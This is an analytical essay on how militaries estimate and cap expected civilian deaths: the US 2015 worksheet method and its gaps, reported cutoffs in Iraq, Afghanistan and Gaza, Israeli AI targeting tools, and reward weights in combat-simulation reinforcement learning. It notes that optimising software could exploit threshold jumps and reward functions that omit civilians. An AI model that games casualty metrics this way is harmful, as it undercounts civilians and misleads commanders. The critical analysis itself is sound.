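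The casualty factor is the method's estimate of the fraction of people in the affected area who will become casualties, and it has only two values. For a guided bomb, it is 1.0 for people outdoors and for people in any building at least partly within the inner half of the radius. It is 0.25 for people in a building that overlaps only the outer half.

Suppose a small block of flats measures 50 by 30 feet and has two floors, giving a floor area of 3,000 square feet. A quarter of it lies inside the radius, so the affected area is 750 square feet. The public copy of the density table is blank, so this example assumes 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 12 by night. Analysts round the total up to a whole number.

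| Casualty factor | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.75 × 4 × 1.0 = 3 | 0.75 × 12 × 1.0 = 9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.75, rounded up to 1 | 0.75 × 12 × 0.25 = 2.25, rounded up to 3 |

With a casualty cutoff value of five and a factor of 1.0, commanders could approve the strike by day but would need approval from a higher authority at night. The analyst would mark the target "Day attack only".

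The result depends heavily on the density. If relatives fleeing another district have doubled the number of people sleeping in the flats, the night estimate should be 18 instead of 9, but analysts who rely on the standard table will not know that.

The casualty factor also changes abruptly with distance, unlike the danger from a real explosion. Suppose the radius is 100 feet. If the nearest wall of the flats is 49 feet from the aimpoint, the factor is 1.0, and if it is 51 feet away, the factor is 0.25. If the affected share stays the same, this two-foot difference cuts the night estimate from 9 to 3, although the residents are in almost the same danger. Software that searched for the aimpoint with the lowest estimate would tend to find and exploit these abrupt changes.

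Deaths and injuries also count equally, because the instruction's definition of a casualty includes both. An estimate of three could mean three deaths or three people with broken arms. If a planning tool used this estimate as C and multiplied it by a penalty, it would penalize an injury as much as a death, even if its designers thought the penalty represented the loss of a life.

### Dual-use sites and human shields

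Some targets, such as power stations, fuel depots and communications networks, serve both soldiers and civilians. The instruction calls these dual-use and always requires a level 5 estimate for them. Analysts normally count everyone inside as a civilian or noncombatant, unless intelligence shows otherwise, and apply a casualty factor of 1.0 to the affected part. They also use the larger radius for a bomb that explodes without mitigation, because they don't assume the walls will protect the people inside.

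However, this cautious rule depends on whether a site is labelled dual-use. Suppose 60 people are spread evenly through a telephone exchange, and half of the building lies inside the radius. They add 30 to the estimate if the commander judges the building to be dual-use, but may add nothing if the commander judges that it serves only the enemy's forces. As a safeguard, the instruction also requires analysts to treat a site as dual-use if civilians operate it.

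Human shields are civilians or noncombatants whose presence at a target may deter an attack on it. Under the instruction, analysts count people whom the enemy forced or tricked into staying near the target, unless they can plan the strike to spare those people. They leave out volunteers, because the instruction treats them as taking a direct part in the hostilities. If nobody knows why the people are there, analysts must count them.

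Twelve people on the roof of a command post can therefore add twelve to the estimate or nothing, depending on whether they are there voluntarily. The instruction recommends watching their pattern of life to find out, but a camera overhead may not show whether someone threatened them. The treatment of volunteers is also open to dispute. The ICRC's 2009 guidance separates physical obstacles from legal ones, so someone who stands on a bridge to protest against its destruction would generally keep their civilian protection, because they do not physically stop a bomb.

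### Who drops out of the count

Besides voluntary shields and healthy enemy fighters, the 2015 method leaves out several groups of people whom a strike could kill:

- People walking or driving past, if planners cannot predict their presence with reasonable certainty. Analysts should still count a predictable crowd, such as spectators at a football match.
- People near most direct-fire weapons, which include tank guns, machine guns, and aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 mm. The instruction requires no formal estimate for these, on the grounds that the danger comes from where the rounds land and not from the explosive effects of the warhead.
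- People whom analysts judge to be shielded by a wall, another building or the terrain.
- Victims of a weapon that malfunctions or of an unknown delivery error.
- Victims of secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off ammunition stored in the target.

The law still protects all these people, and commanders must consider any expected harm to them. But software that took its civilian count only from the worksheet would give them zero weight. Suppose one car a minute, carrying two people, takes 15 seconds to cross the hazard area. At any moment there is a 25% chance that a car is inside, so on average 0.5 people are in danger. Over a hundred similar strikes, about fifty people would be in the hazard area when the bomb hit, and the estimates would include none of them.

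Analysts can also miss civilians when they rely on old images. Under the instruction, the imagery behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander or a designated representative can extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. If the version in force in 2026 kept this rule, the analysts preparing the Minab strike should have had recent images showing the wall between the school and the naval compound. However, according to a footnote, the rule does not set a standard for refreshing intelligence databases. A target's database entry can therefore stay out of date even while analysts use recent images to look for civilians around the target.

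The method also does not limit a commander's right of self-defence when troops are under attack, although the force used should not exceed what a decisive response requires. The estimate therefore has the least influence when protecting soldiers conflicts most directly with protecting civilians.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes such a case. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot, was escorting a US Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions as it entered a town. Cantwell says the rules would have allowed 500-pound bombs on the buildings where the gunmen were. But no vehicles were exploding and nobody in the convoy was being killed, so he and the other pilot held back for fear of hitting nearby civilians, accepting a longer period of risk to the soldiers. An AC-130 gunship arrived 15 minutes later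 and destroyed the firing positions. The 2015 instruction requires no formal estimate for the option the pilots preferred, because an AC-130's guns are no larger than 105 mm.

### Deaths that come later

Most of the method deals with injuries on impact. The main exceptions are for targets that could spread something dangerous. If a strike might release a toxic cloud, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency models where it would drift. The Naval Oceanographic Office estimates flood casualties if the target is a dam or a raised canal, and a military medical intelligence centre assesses contamination of air, water, food and soil. Analysts add these casualties to the total if the hazard is the target itself or if they cannot protect a hazardous site nearby.

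The worksheet has no separate entry for people who die because a strike cut off their electricity, water or medical care. Under the instruction, power lines that serve civilians are protected objects, and analysts must look for ways to spare them. If they find none, and nothing else in the area is at risk, the result is still "low", even if the power line supplies a hospital, because the formula does not include the hospital's patients.

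The missing deaths could outnumber the ones in the estimate. In its simplest form, the calculation would be

$$\text{delayed deaths} = N \times \Delta r$$

where N is the number of people who lose a service and Δr is the increase in each person's risk of death. If 200,000 people lose clean water and the risk for each rises by one in 10,000, the strike causes 20 deaths. A planner who saw an immediate estimate of three would be missing most of the harm.

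Uncertainty about the number of such deaths is a reason to use a range, because leaving them out amounts to predicting zero. The argument against adding them is that planners can't predict them well. The number depends on how quickly engineers repair the damage, whether hospitals have generators, and what both sides attack next. Several strikes may also cause a failure that none would have caused alone, which makes it hard to assign the deaths to one attack. But the proportionality rule covers harm that an attacker may expect, so what matters is whether planners can foresee the effect. They can often foresee that a hospital will lose power if they destroy its only supply line, even if they can't say how many patients will die.

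### What software automates

The arithmetic of the 2015 method is simple enough to do by hand, though analysts have used computers for it for years. The Joint Targeting School gives students 90 minutes for the practical exam if they use an electronic format or worksheet and 105 if they use a calculator. Its one-hour introduction to automated estimation comes after both exams and is not tested. Analysts who learn the method by hand are better able to notice when a program gives an implausible answer, but the course teaches them little about how the programs fail. The 2015 instruction left that to the units they later joined, which had to confirm that new analysts were proficient with the local tools.

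Newer software helps mainly with finding civilians. Palantir, the data company that supplies much of Project Maven, has a tool that searches for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the tool always checks the US no-strike list, and users choose the search distance, any other sources and how many checks to run. This automates part of level 1. The tool runs an ordinary database search that doesn't need AI, but its settings affect which civilians are counted. If users set the distance at 200 metres and the weapon is dangerous out to 300, the tool will miss a clinic at 250.

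Another Palantir application uses AI to find information that is not already in a database. It can scan videos, photographs, social media posts and aid workers' reports for signs of civilians, and a human operator confirms or rejects each finding. A Palantir engineer said it can track civilians who are only passing through, whom the 2015 method leaves out unless planners can predict their presence. If this tracking works, planners could include these civilians in the estimate or wait for them to leave.

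The tool could also create false confidence. A report of no civilians may mean that none are there, or that the software failed to detect them. Phone location data, which Palantir suggests as another source, will miss small children and anyone whose phone is switched off. If ten people are in a house and the software has an 80% chance of detecting each one, it will find eight on average. Planners who replace the density table's figure with the software's count need to correct for the people it misses.

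Automation could also produce detailed estimates faster than human analysts could. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. At half an hour each, 10,000 estimates would take 625 eight-hour shifts. Deptula welcomes the tools for smaller wars but thinks they would not apply to such a conflict, because its main targets would be invasion forces, supply lines and commanders in deep bunkers away from civilians. A Pentagon official, speaking anonymously to the magazine, disagreed that civilians would be safer and warned that Chinese jamming could divert weapons onto them. The 2015 method would not count those victims either, because it assumes that guidance systems work.

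Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could improve estimates, for example by modelling local building materials or the effects of damaged infrastructure. But Spink sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time needed to understand who lives around a target. Any time the software saves could go towards checking each target again or towards more strikes, and the software's designers don't control which.

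### Numbers and judgment

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support software may reduce the proportionality assessment to a computation and push aside legal and ethical judgment. Dorsey grants that such tools can help protect civilians, but sees them as continuing a long habit of turning hard judgments into thresholds and statistical models. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) traces that habit to the Vietnam War and argues that overreliance on models may make civilian harm seem normal.

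A casualty estimate could mislead a commander through anchoring, because people who have heard a number tend to stay close to it even when new information should move them further. A commander who has seen an estimate of three and then learns that families have moved into the building may raise it to five or six, although a fresh count would give twelve. A single figure also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. If the night density in the block of flats could be from 8 to 16, the estimate runs from 6 to 12. A commander with a limit of ten who sees only the middle figure of 9 would not know that the toll could exceed the limit.

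The 2015 instruction contains some evidence for Dorsey's concern. The last of its five questions covers both whether the harm is excessive and whether a higher commander must decide. The appendix on level 5 repeats that question without the part about excessive harm. An analyst who followed only the appendix might conclude that no further judgment is needed when the estimate is below the cutoff. The appendix does restate the proportionality rule, so the omission may just be careless drafting, but it shows how easily the question of who must approve a strike can replace the question of whether the strike is lawful.

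Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that the numbers make the weighing open to audit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a repeatable method, so that two analysts with the same information would reach about the same result. Analysts must tell the commander about their assumptions and uncertainties, and record the assumptions in the target's electronic file. An investigator can later return to the worksheet, replace a density of 12 with the 24 that neighbours report, and find that the estimate should have been 18 instead of 9. Investigators can also compare the prediction with the actual toll. They could not make these checks on a commander's unrecorded feeling that the harm was acceptable, and relying on judgment alone would not remove bias.

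The instruction also warns against some of the misuse that Dorsey fears. It says that the values are not "ground truth" and that nobody should present a level 5 estimate as a precise casualty count. Commanders under pressure may still forget these warnings, and Dorsey argues in part that greater speed will leave them less time to remember.

The reply supports estimating casualties better than it supports weighing them against military advantage. Predicting how many people are in a building is an empirical task, and a written calculation is easier to correct than an impression. But the worksheet has no column for military advantage. An auditor could use it to establish that a commander accepted nine expected casualties, but not what the commander expected to gain. If commanders recorded the expected advantage beside each estimate, even in words rather than numbers, a reviewer could see whether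 similar gains had been used to justify very different numbers of expected casualties.

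## Limits on expected civilian deaths, from Iraq to Gaza

From the early 2000s until 2018, US commanders used a numerical cutoff to help decide whether the casualty estimate for a target was low enough. The 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff calls this number the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. If an estimate exceeds it, the command running the operation must send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, unless the rules of engagement give that decision to someone at a lower level.

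The President or the Secretary of Defense sets the cutoff for each operation. If neither gives guidance, the commander for the region may set one. A higher authority can approve a strike above the cutoff. A commander must refuse a strike even below the cutoff if the expected harm is excessive. The instruction states that nothing in its method "limits or increases" anyone's obligations under the law of war.

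### How a cutoff can work as a price

Referring a strike takes time, and the target may leave or the higher authority may refuse. If a is the chance that approval arrives while the strike is still possible, and M is the value of the strike, then crossing the cutoff costs the commander

$$(1-a)\,M$$

If strikes with more than five expected casualties need approval, and approval has a 70% chance of arriving in time, then an increase from five expected casualties to six reduces the strike's expected value by 30%. An increase from one to five has no effect, as with a hard limit, and an increase from six to sixty causes no further reduction unless a higher estimate makes refusal more likely.

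The cutoff also applies to each strike separately. If it is five, a hundred strikes with four expected deaths each need no referral, although the total is 400 expected deaths, while a single strike with six expected deaths may be referred as high as the President. Lattimer (2023), in *Assessing Israel’s Approach to Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities in Gaza*, repeats the phrase "death by a thousand proportional strikes" as a description of the US-led campaign in the Iraqi city of Mosul and the Syrian city of Raqqa.

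### The American numbers

The cutoff began partly as a way to let strikes go ahead. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, ran a Predator drone unit on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. Gersten told Defense Daily in 2021 that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into a car in Kandahar that night, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the strike because four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten says they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him.

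Some months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree in advance on limits for expected civilian deaths. Gersten says the aim was to give commanders an answer to lawyers and others who questioned their decisions. With a limit of six, a general who saw four possible civilians could have fired.

The rules of engagement are classified, so the reported values come from officers' recollections. Gersten spoke on the record, while the Military Times report of April 2016 relied on six anonymous defence officials and a recently retired officer.

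| Operation | Reported cutoff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily |
| Troop surge in Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Troop surge in Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, most targets until late 2016 | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Iraq and Syria, some areas by early 2016 | Up to 10 | Military Times |

The last two rows overlap, but both may be right. According to Military Times, a higher value could apply to an area as small as a city block and last only a few hours. The value also depended on the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

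Gersten also described sometimes waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, in 2015 and 2016 to ask for authority to exceed the cutoff and risk 15 civilian casualties. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If that is accurate, the referrals delayed these strikes but didn't stop any. The cutoff may still have prevented some strikes, because an officer who has to wake a general will probably drop the weaker cases first. Military Times reported that commanders had left seven Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa standing because civilians were too close.

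A limit on expected civilian deaths can't prevent a strike when the estimate is too low. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in Mosul. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

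### After the number

The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018 and set no other number in its place. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such cutoffs "either effective or useful". Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting officer who advised the Dutch group PAX, said that civilian harm mitigation had replaced the cutoff. This is a cycle of training, planning, tracking and investigating casualties, and changing tactics in response. Lattimer notes that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for this work does not mention cutoffs.

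Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the 2022 programme called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper risk analysis before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. It also lowered the level of command that can authorise lethal force. Like raising a cutoff, this means fewer strikes go to a senior official.

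Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme although senior officers had advised him to keep it, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). Rose and Allam report that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts and that the administration may partly restore the programme. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team for reducing civilian harm at Central Command, which oversees the war with Iran, went from ten people to one. The Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

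No cutoff for the war with Iran appears to have become public. If the 2018 decision still stands, there may not be one. Commanders in that war still had to decide how much civilian harm was too much, but there is no known figure from which to infer how much weight they gave it.

### How Israel's software found people

Much more has come out about the limits Israel used in Gaza after Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Those limits applied to targets that software had helped find. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes three of the tools. The Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores how likely people are to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy? tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

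Human Rights Watch bases its account of Lavender partly on a February 2023 talk by an Israeli intelligence officer about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the organisation believes was Lavender or shared its technology. The tool's developers gave it records of people the military already suspected, along with unlabelled records of the wider population. The software identified traits the suspects shared and scored everyone else on them. This method, called positive-unlabelled learning, uses no records labelled as civilian, so the software can't easily identify which of those traits are also common among people with no link to an armed group.

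A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished in December 2024, lists some of the traits that could raise a person's score: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones and addresses often, and appearing in Hamas files. Civilians fleeing a bombardment also change phones and addresses, so the war may have made some of them look more suspicious.

Israeli officers set the Lavender score above which a person could become a target. According to Ynetnews, anonymous sources said that the military approved extensive use of the system after an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found it 90% accurate. Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people. If the 90% accuracy rate applied to all 37,000, about 3,700 were marked by mistake.

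Human checks could have removed some of those names. The Post's sources said the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any confirmation. Another source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. That check would rule out a woman carrying a marked man's phone, but not a man whom Lavender had marked wrongly.

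Another program estimated how many civilians were still in an area. A soldier told the Post that his unit had used it for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program estimated the number of people present from the phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided that by the number who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25% or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Because this threshold is a percentage, it allows more people to be at risk in larger buildings. At 25% occupancy, a house for eight would have two people in it and a tower block for 200 would have 50.

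### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom troops may attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. It added that commanders must assess the expected advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and do not do so "categorically". It told the Post that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate.

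Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts conflict most directly over prediction. In the February 2023 talk, the head of data science in the military's signals intelligence unit described software that rates people on their suspected links to militants. The military's denial could still be accurate if that software was not Lavender, or if the military counts a score as information for an analyst and not as an identification. Either way, much depends on how analysts used the score, which only the anonymous sources have described in any detail. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence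 points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy.

### Allowances by rank

In the PBS interview *Israel targets infrastructure in Gaza to ramp up civilian pressure on Hamas*, Yuval Abraham explained that the Israeli military uses the term "collateral damage degrees" for the number of civilians it allows soldiers to kill in a strike. Two of his sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the number was 15 or 20 for each junior Hamas operative whom Lavender had marked. It was far higher for commanders. Dawn quotes another of his sources on a strike on 2 December 2023 against the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya battalion: "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

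Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, gave the Post a similar figure of about 15 civilians for a low-ranking member. In 2014, the accepted number was one civilian for a high-level target, according to Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military whom the Post cites by name.

According to a Reuters summary in GDN Online, The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the Gaza war let mid-ranking Israeli officers approve strikes on a wide range of targets when up to 20 civilians were at risk. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped to select targets. The Jerusalem Post adds that the military had previously attacked some fighters only when they were alone outside, and that the order allowed strikes on them at home among relatives and neighbours.

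In The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the Israeli military acknowledges that it changed its rules of engagement, but says that its methods have consistently been lawful and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. It did not confirm the figure of 20 there. The allowances of 15 and 20 civilian deaths therefore still rest on anonymous testimony. Several news organisations and a human rights group have reported similar figures, but some of the same soldiers may have spoken to more than one of them.

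The record of strikes is consistent with a high limit on expected civilian deaths but can't prove there was one. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* cites the group's own count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. In some of them, planners may have expected fewer deaths or chosen targets they valued more than one junior fighter.

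On 31 October 2023, Israeli aircraft bombed the Jabalia refugee camp. Airwars counted at least 126 civilian deaths, including 69 children. The Israeli military said that it had killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander, along with other fighters, and had struck between the buildings to destroy tunnels underneath. A spokesman said that the collapse of nearby buildings could not be avoided. Lattimer replies that planners must count any collapse they can foresee, and argues that the density of the camp and the size of the bombs must have produced a very high estimate of civilian deaths. He concludes that Israel accepted several times more expected civilian casualties than the United States or Britain had in any operation against Islamic State. No estimate for the strike is public, and the tunnels and other fighters added to the expected military advantage, so the strike doesn't show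 how many civilian deaths the planners would have accepted to kill Biari alone.

### What the allowances imply

An allowance only reveals a weight if officers were willing to use all of it. Suppose an officer would attack a junior fighter even with 15 civilian deaths expected. In the sum form, with g as the value of killing the fighter, the strike is the better choice only if

$$15\,w_c < g$$

so the fighter's death must be worth more than 15 civilian lives. If one target in ten is not a fighter, the strike brings an average gain of only 0.9g, and its expected civilian toll rises to 15.1. The fighter's death must then be worth about 17 civilian lives. Mistaken targets add little to the toll here. In a hundred such strikes ten people would die because of a wrong label, compared with 1,500 bystanders.

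Part of the gain g is saving Israelis whom the fighter might have killed. If that were the only gain, and each junior fighter would otherwise have killed one Israeli soldier, the officer would be valuing one soldier's life at more than those of 15 Palestinian civilians. If only one fighter in five would have killed a soldier, the figure would be more than 75 civilians. Other gains, such as weakening Hamas as an organisation, would lower these figures.

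If Mimran's figure for 2014 is right and the military accepted one civilian death for a senior target but not two, w_c was more than half of that target's value. If it later accepted 15 for a junior fighter, w_c was less than a fifteenth of that fighter's value. Even if a junior fighter was worth as much as a senior one, the weight on a civilian relative to a target fell by a factor of more than 7.5. Israel could reply that the attack of 7 October raised the value of killing a Hamas member and left the value of a civilian unchanged. The figures determine only the ratio, so they are consistent with either a lower value for civilians or a higher value for targets.

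The choice of bomb gives another measure. According to Abraham's sources, the military preferred unguided bombs for junior targets, because guided ones were expensive and scarce. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) contrasts Israel's conduct of the war with its earlier practice of trying to hit only the room where militants were. If a guided bomb would spare ΔC civilians and cost k more, choosing the unguided one implies

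$$w_c < \frac{k}{\Delta C}$$

Suppose the guided bomb costs $30,000 more than the unguided one and would spare two people. Choosing the unguided bomb to save money then means valuing each of them at less than $15,000. The guided bomb may be worth more than its price, because a scarce bomb used now can't be used later on a more important target. The IDF disputes that its unguided bombs are imprecise. It says that aircraft systems calculate the release point to achieve high precision, that other developed militaries use such bombs, and that most of the munitions in its strikes are guided.

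### Accumulation across strikes

The New York Times also found that Israel had removed a limit on the total number of civilians whom its strikes could put at risk each day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. A daily limit does something that a limit on each strike can't. If C_i is the number of civilians at risk in strike i, and D is the daily limit, the rule is

$$C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n \le D$$

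If the limit were 20 expected civilian deaths per strike and 100 per day, commanders could carry out five strikes expected to kill 20 civilians each, or 25 strikes expected to kill four each. Commanders who wanted to hit more targets would have a reason to choose smaller bombs or times when fewer civilians would be nearby, even for strikes already far below the per-strike limit. Without the daily limit, the rules would give them no reason to reduce expected deaths further once a strike met the per-strike limit.

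When software finds targets faster, a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths per target gives an army less control over the total. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the Gospel software produced 100 a day. With an allowance of 20 expected civilian deaths per target, the maximum would rise from 1,000 a year to 2,000 a day. Actual strikes put far fewer people at risk than these maximums allow.

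The law does not require a limit on total civilian deaths. Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* (2026) explains that proportionality applies to specific attacks, judged on the information the attackers reasonably had at the time. For the same reason, a campaign's average ratio does not show that each attack was lawful. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) recounts that in December 2023 an Israeli spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". The true ratio is in dispute, and the BESA Center (2026), an Israeli think tank, rejects the casualty data from Gaza's health ministry. Even an agreed ratio would be little guide to how many expected civilian deaths were allowed per strike. If nine strikes each kill one fighter and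 no civilians, and a tenth kills one fighter and 20 civilians, the ratio is two to one, but the tenth strike may still have been unlawful.

### Whether a preset number is lawful

Critics object that a limit set in advance for every junior fighter can't account for the military advantage of a particular attack, which is different for a rocket engineer than for a guard who has stopped reporting for duty. Lattimer also reports concerns that the US cutoff obscured the duty to minimise harm in attacks where expected civilian deaths were below it, and that it could work as a licence to kill.

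Some media and human rights organisations have gone further and called the cutoff a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, argues that the charge fails because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires a particular state of mind for a conviction. A commander who follows a rule about who must approve a strike does not thereby intend to attack civilians. But Graham attaches the condition that commanders must not apply the number "presumptively" or "conclusively", so an estimate below the cutoff should not create even a starting assumption that the strike is proportionate.

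Graham's argument supports using the cutoff as a tool of command. Lattimer points out that commanders need rules they can apply quickly and that hold up under the stress of battle. A government can also set the cutoff well below what the law would allow, for example to keep public support. But Graham's argument is about criminal guilt, and a strike can violate the proportionality rule without anyone being guilty of a crime.

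The legality of the Israeli allowances therefore depends mostly on what officers did when an estimate fell below the allowance. The practice would meet Graham's condition if they weighed each strike and used the allowance only to decide who had to approve it, though individual strikes could still be excessive. It would not if they treated 15 expected deaths as acceptable for any junior fighter. The IDF's statement that it does not make its assessments categorically fits the first, lawful approach, but the sources who spoke of a number they were "allowed" to kill described something closer to the second.

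Abolishing the cutoff for expected civilian deaths may also have a drawback. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a cutoff forces officials to discuss, before they enter a conflict, what level of civilian casualties is acceptable. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cutoff is lower. The cutoff may not explain all of that difference, because armies tend to raise it for the heaviest urban fighting, which would kill more civilians under any rule.

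Deptula, the retired Air Force general, thinks a very low limit can backfire. He argues that the limit of zero was far stricter than the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Garlasco complained that the Pentagon rarely compared its estimates with the actual deaths, so a limit on the estimate served little purpose. His complaint is a reason to check the estimates, whether commanders apply a limit to them or weigh them without one.

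Without a written limit on expected civilian deaths, commanders may weigh civilian lives differently, and outsiders can infer those weights only if they learn what each commander expected to gain and how many people each expected to die. A legislature or court could at least ask who chose a written limit of 20, when, and for which targets.

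## Reward functions and optimisers in combat simulation

Researchers who train planning software on simulated battles publish their reward weights, often in a short table, whereas the casualty limits in Iraq and Gaza are publicly known mainly because officers and soldiers talked about them. The tables usually have one weight for friendly losses and another for enemy losses, and civilians rarely appear in them.

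### From points to tactics

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step the program, which researchers call an agent, observes the state of the simulated battle, such as the positions of both sides, and picks an action, such as moving or firing. The simulator returns a new state and some points. Over thousands of battles the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, so as to collect more points. What it maximises is the expected value of

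$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where each r is the points earned at one step. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less.

The discount factor, γ, also affects how much a death counts. A death 50 steps ahead counts for 61% of a death now if γ is 0.99, but only 8% if γ is 0.95. Designers usually choose γ to make training work, but a low value means the agent's objective gives little weight to deaths that its current moves cause much later.

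### TigerClaw

The US Army Research Laboratory built TigerClaw, a command scenario in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. A Blue force must cross a dry riverbed and eliminate a Red force occupying a neutral city. In *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (2022), Waytowich, Hare and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for crossing the riverbed and for each Red unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for retreating and for each Blue unit lost. Harm to the city's residents did not affect the score.

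One Blue unit, one Red unit and one crossing are therefore worth the same. If a Blue unit crosses, destroys a Red unit and is then lost, the score still rises by 10 points.

Waytowich and colleagues trained some agents in the ordinary way, from the start of the battle. They trained others with a curriculum in which the agent first took over near the end of a battle that a human had played well, then from earlier and earlier points. Each agent trained for about 112,000 simulated battles. The table gives average losses for the human and for the two agents that saw the battlefield as an image. The last column applies the 10-point weights to those losses and leaves out the points for crossing.

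| Who commanded Blue | Blue losses | Red losses | Points from losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 2.80 | 17.00 | 142 |
| Agent with curriculum | 2.94 | 13.17 | 102 |
| Agent without curriculum | 13.57 | 15.02 | 15 |

The agent without the curriculum destroyed more of the enemy than the other agent, but lost more than four times as many of its own units. It would score higher only if the penalty for losing a Blue unit were less than about 1.7 points, so the ranking of the two agents doesn't depend much on the exact weight on own-force losses. The results include no count of civilians, so nobody can run the same check for them.

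The points also don't depend on how many people a unit contains. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) explains that the game represents each side down to the level of platoons. If one unit stands for a tank platoon of 16 soldiers and another for an infantry platoon of 40, then at 10 points per unit a soldier is worth 0.63 points in the first and 0.25 in the second.

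### Two plans under TigerClaw scoring

Suppose the agent has two plans and the crossing points are the same for both. Plan A destroys five Red units, loses one Blue unit and kills 20 civilians. Plan B destroys four, loses one and kills nobody else. Plan A scores 50 − 10 = 40 points and plan B scores 40 − 10 = 30, so the agent prefers A. If each civilian death cost w points, A would still win as long as

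$$40 - 20w > 30, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 0.5$$

At half a point each, 20 civilians weigh as much as one military unit of either side.

A designer might try to set w by giving a civilian the same weight as one of Blue's soldiers. In a unit of n soldiers, each is worth 10/n points, which is more than half a point only if n is below 20. With tank platoons of 16, the penalty is 0.63 points per civilian, so A falls to 27.5 and B wins. With infantry platoons of 40, the penalty is 0.25, so A falls only to 35 and still wins. Counting lives equally gives opposite answers here because the 10 points were not meant as a sum of lives. Part of them reflects the unit's usefulness, and removing that part would lower the penalty for a civilian further.

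### Other ways to price one's own losses

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark for research on teams of agents, has a setting for how much allied losses count relative to enemy losses in the reward. At zero, allied losses do not directly reduce the reward, while at one, damage to either side counts equally. Although the benchmark is a game rather than a weapon, it shows how easily the weight given to soldiers becomes an adjustable parameter.

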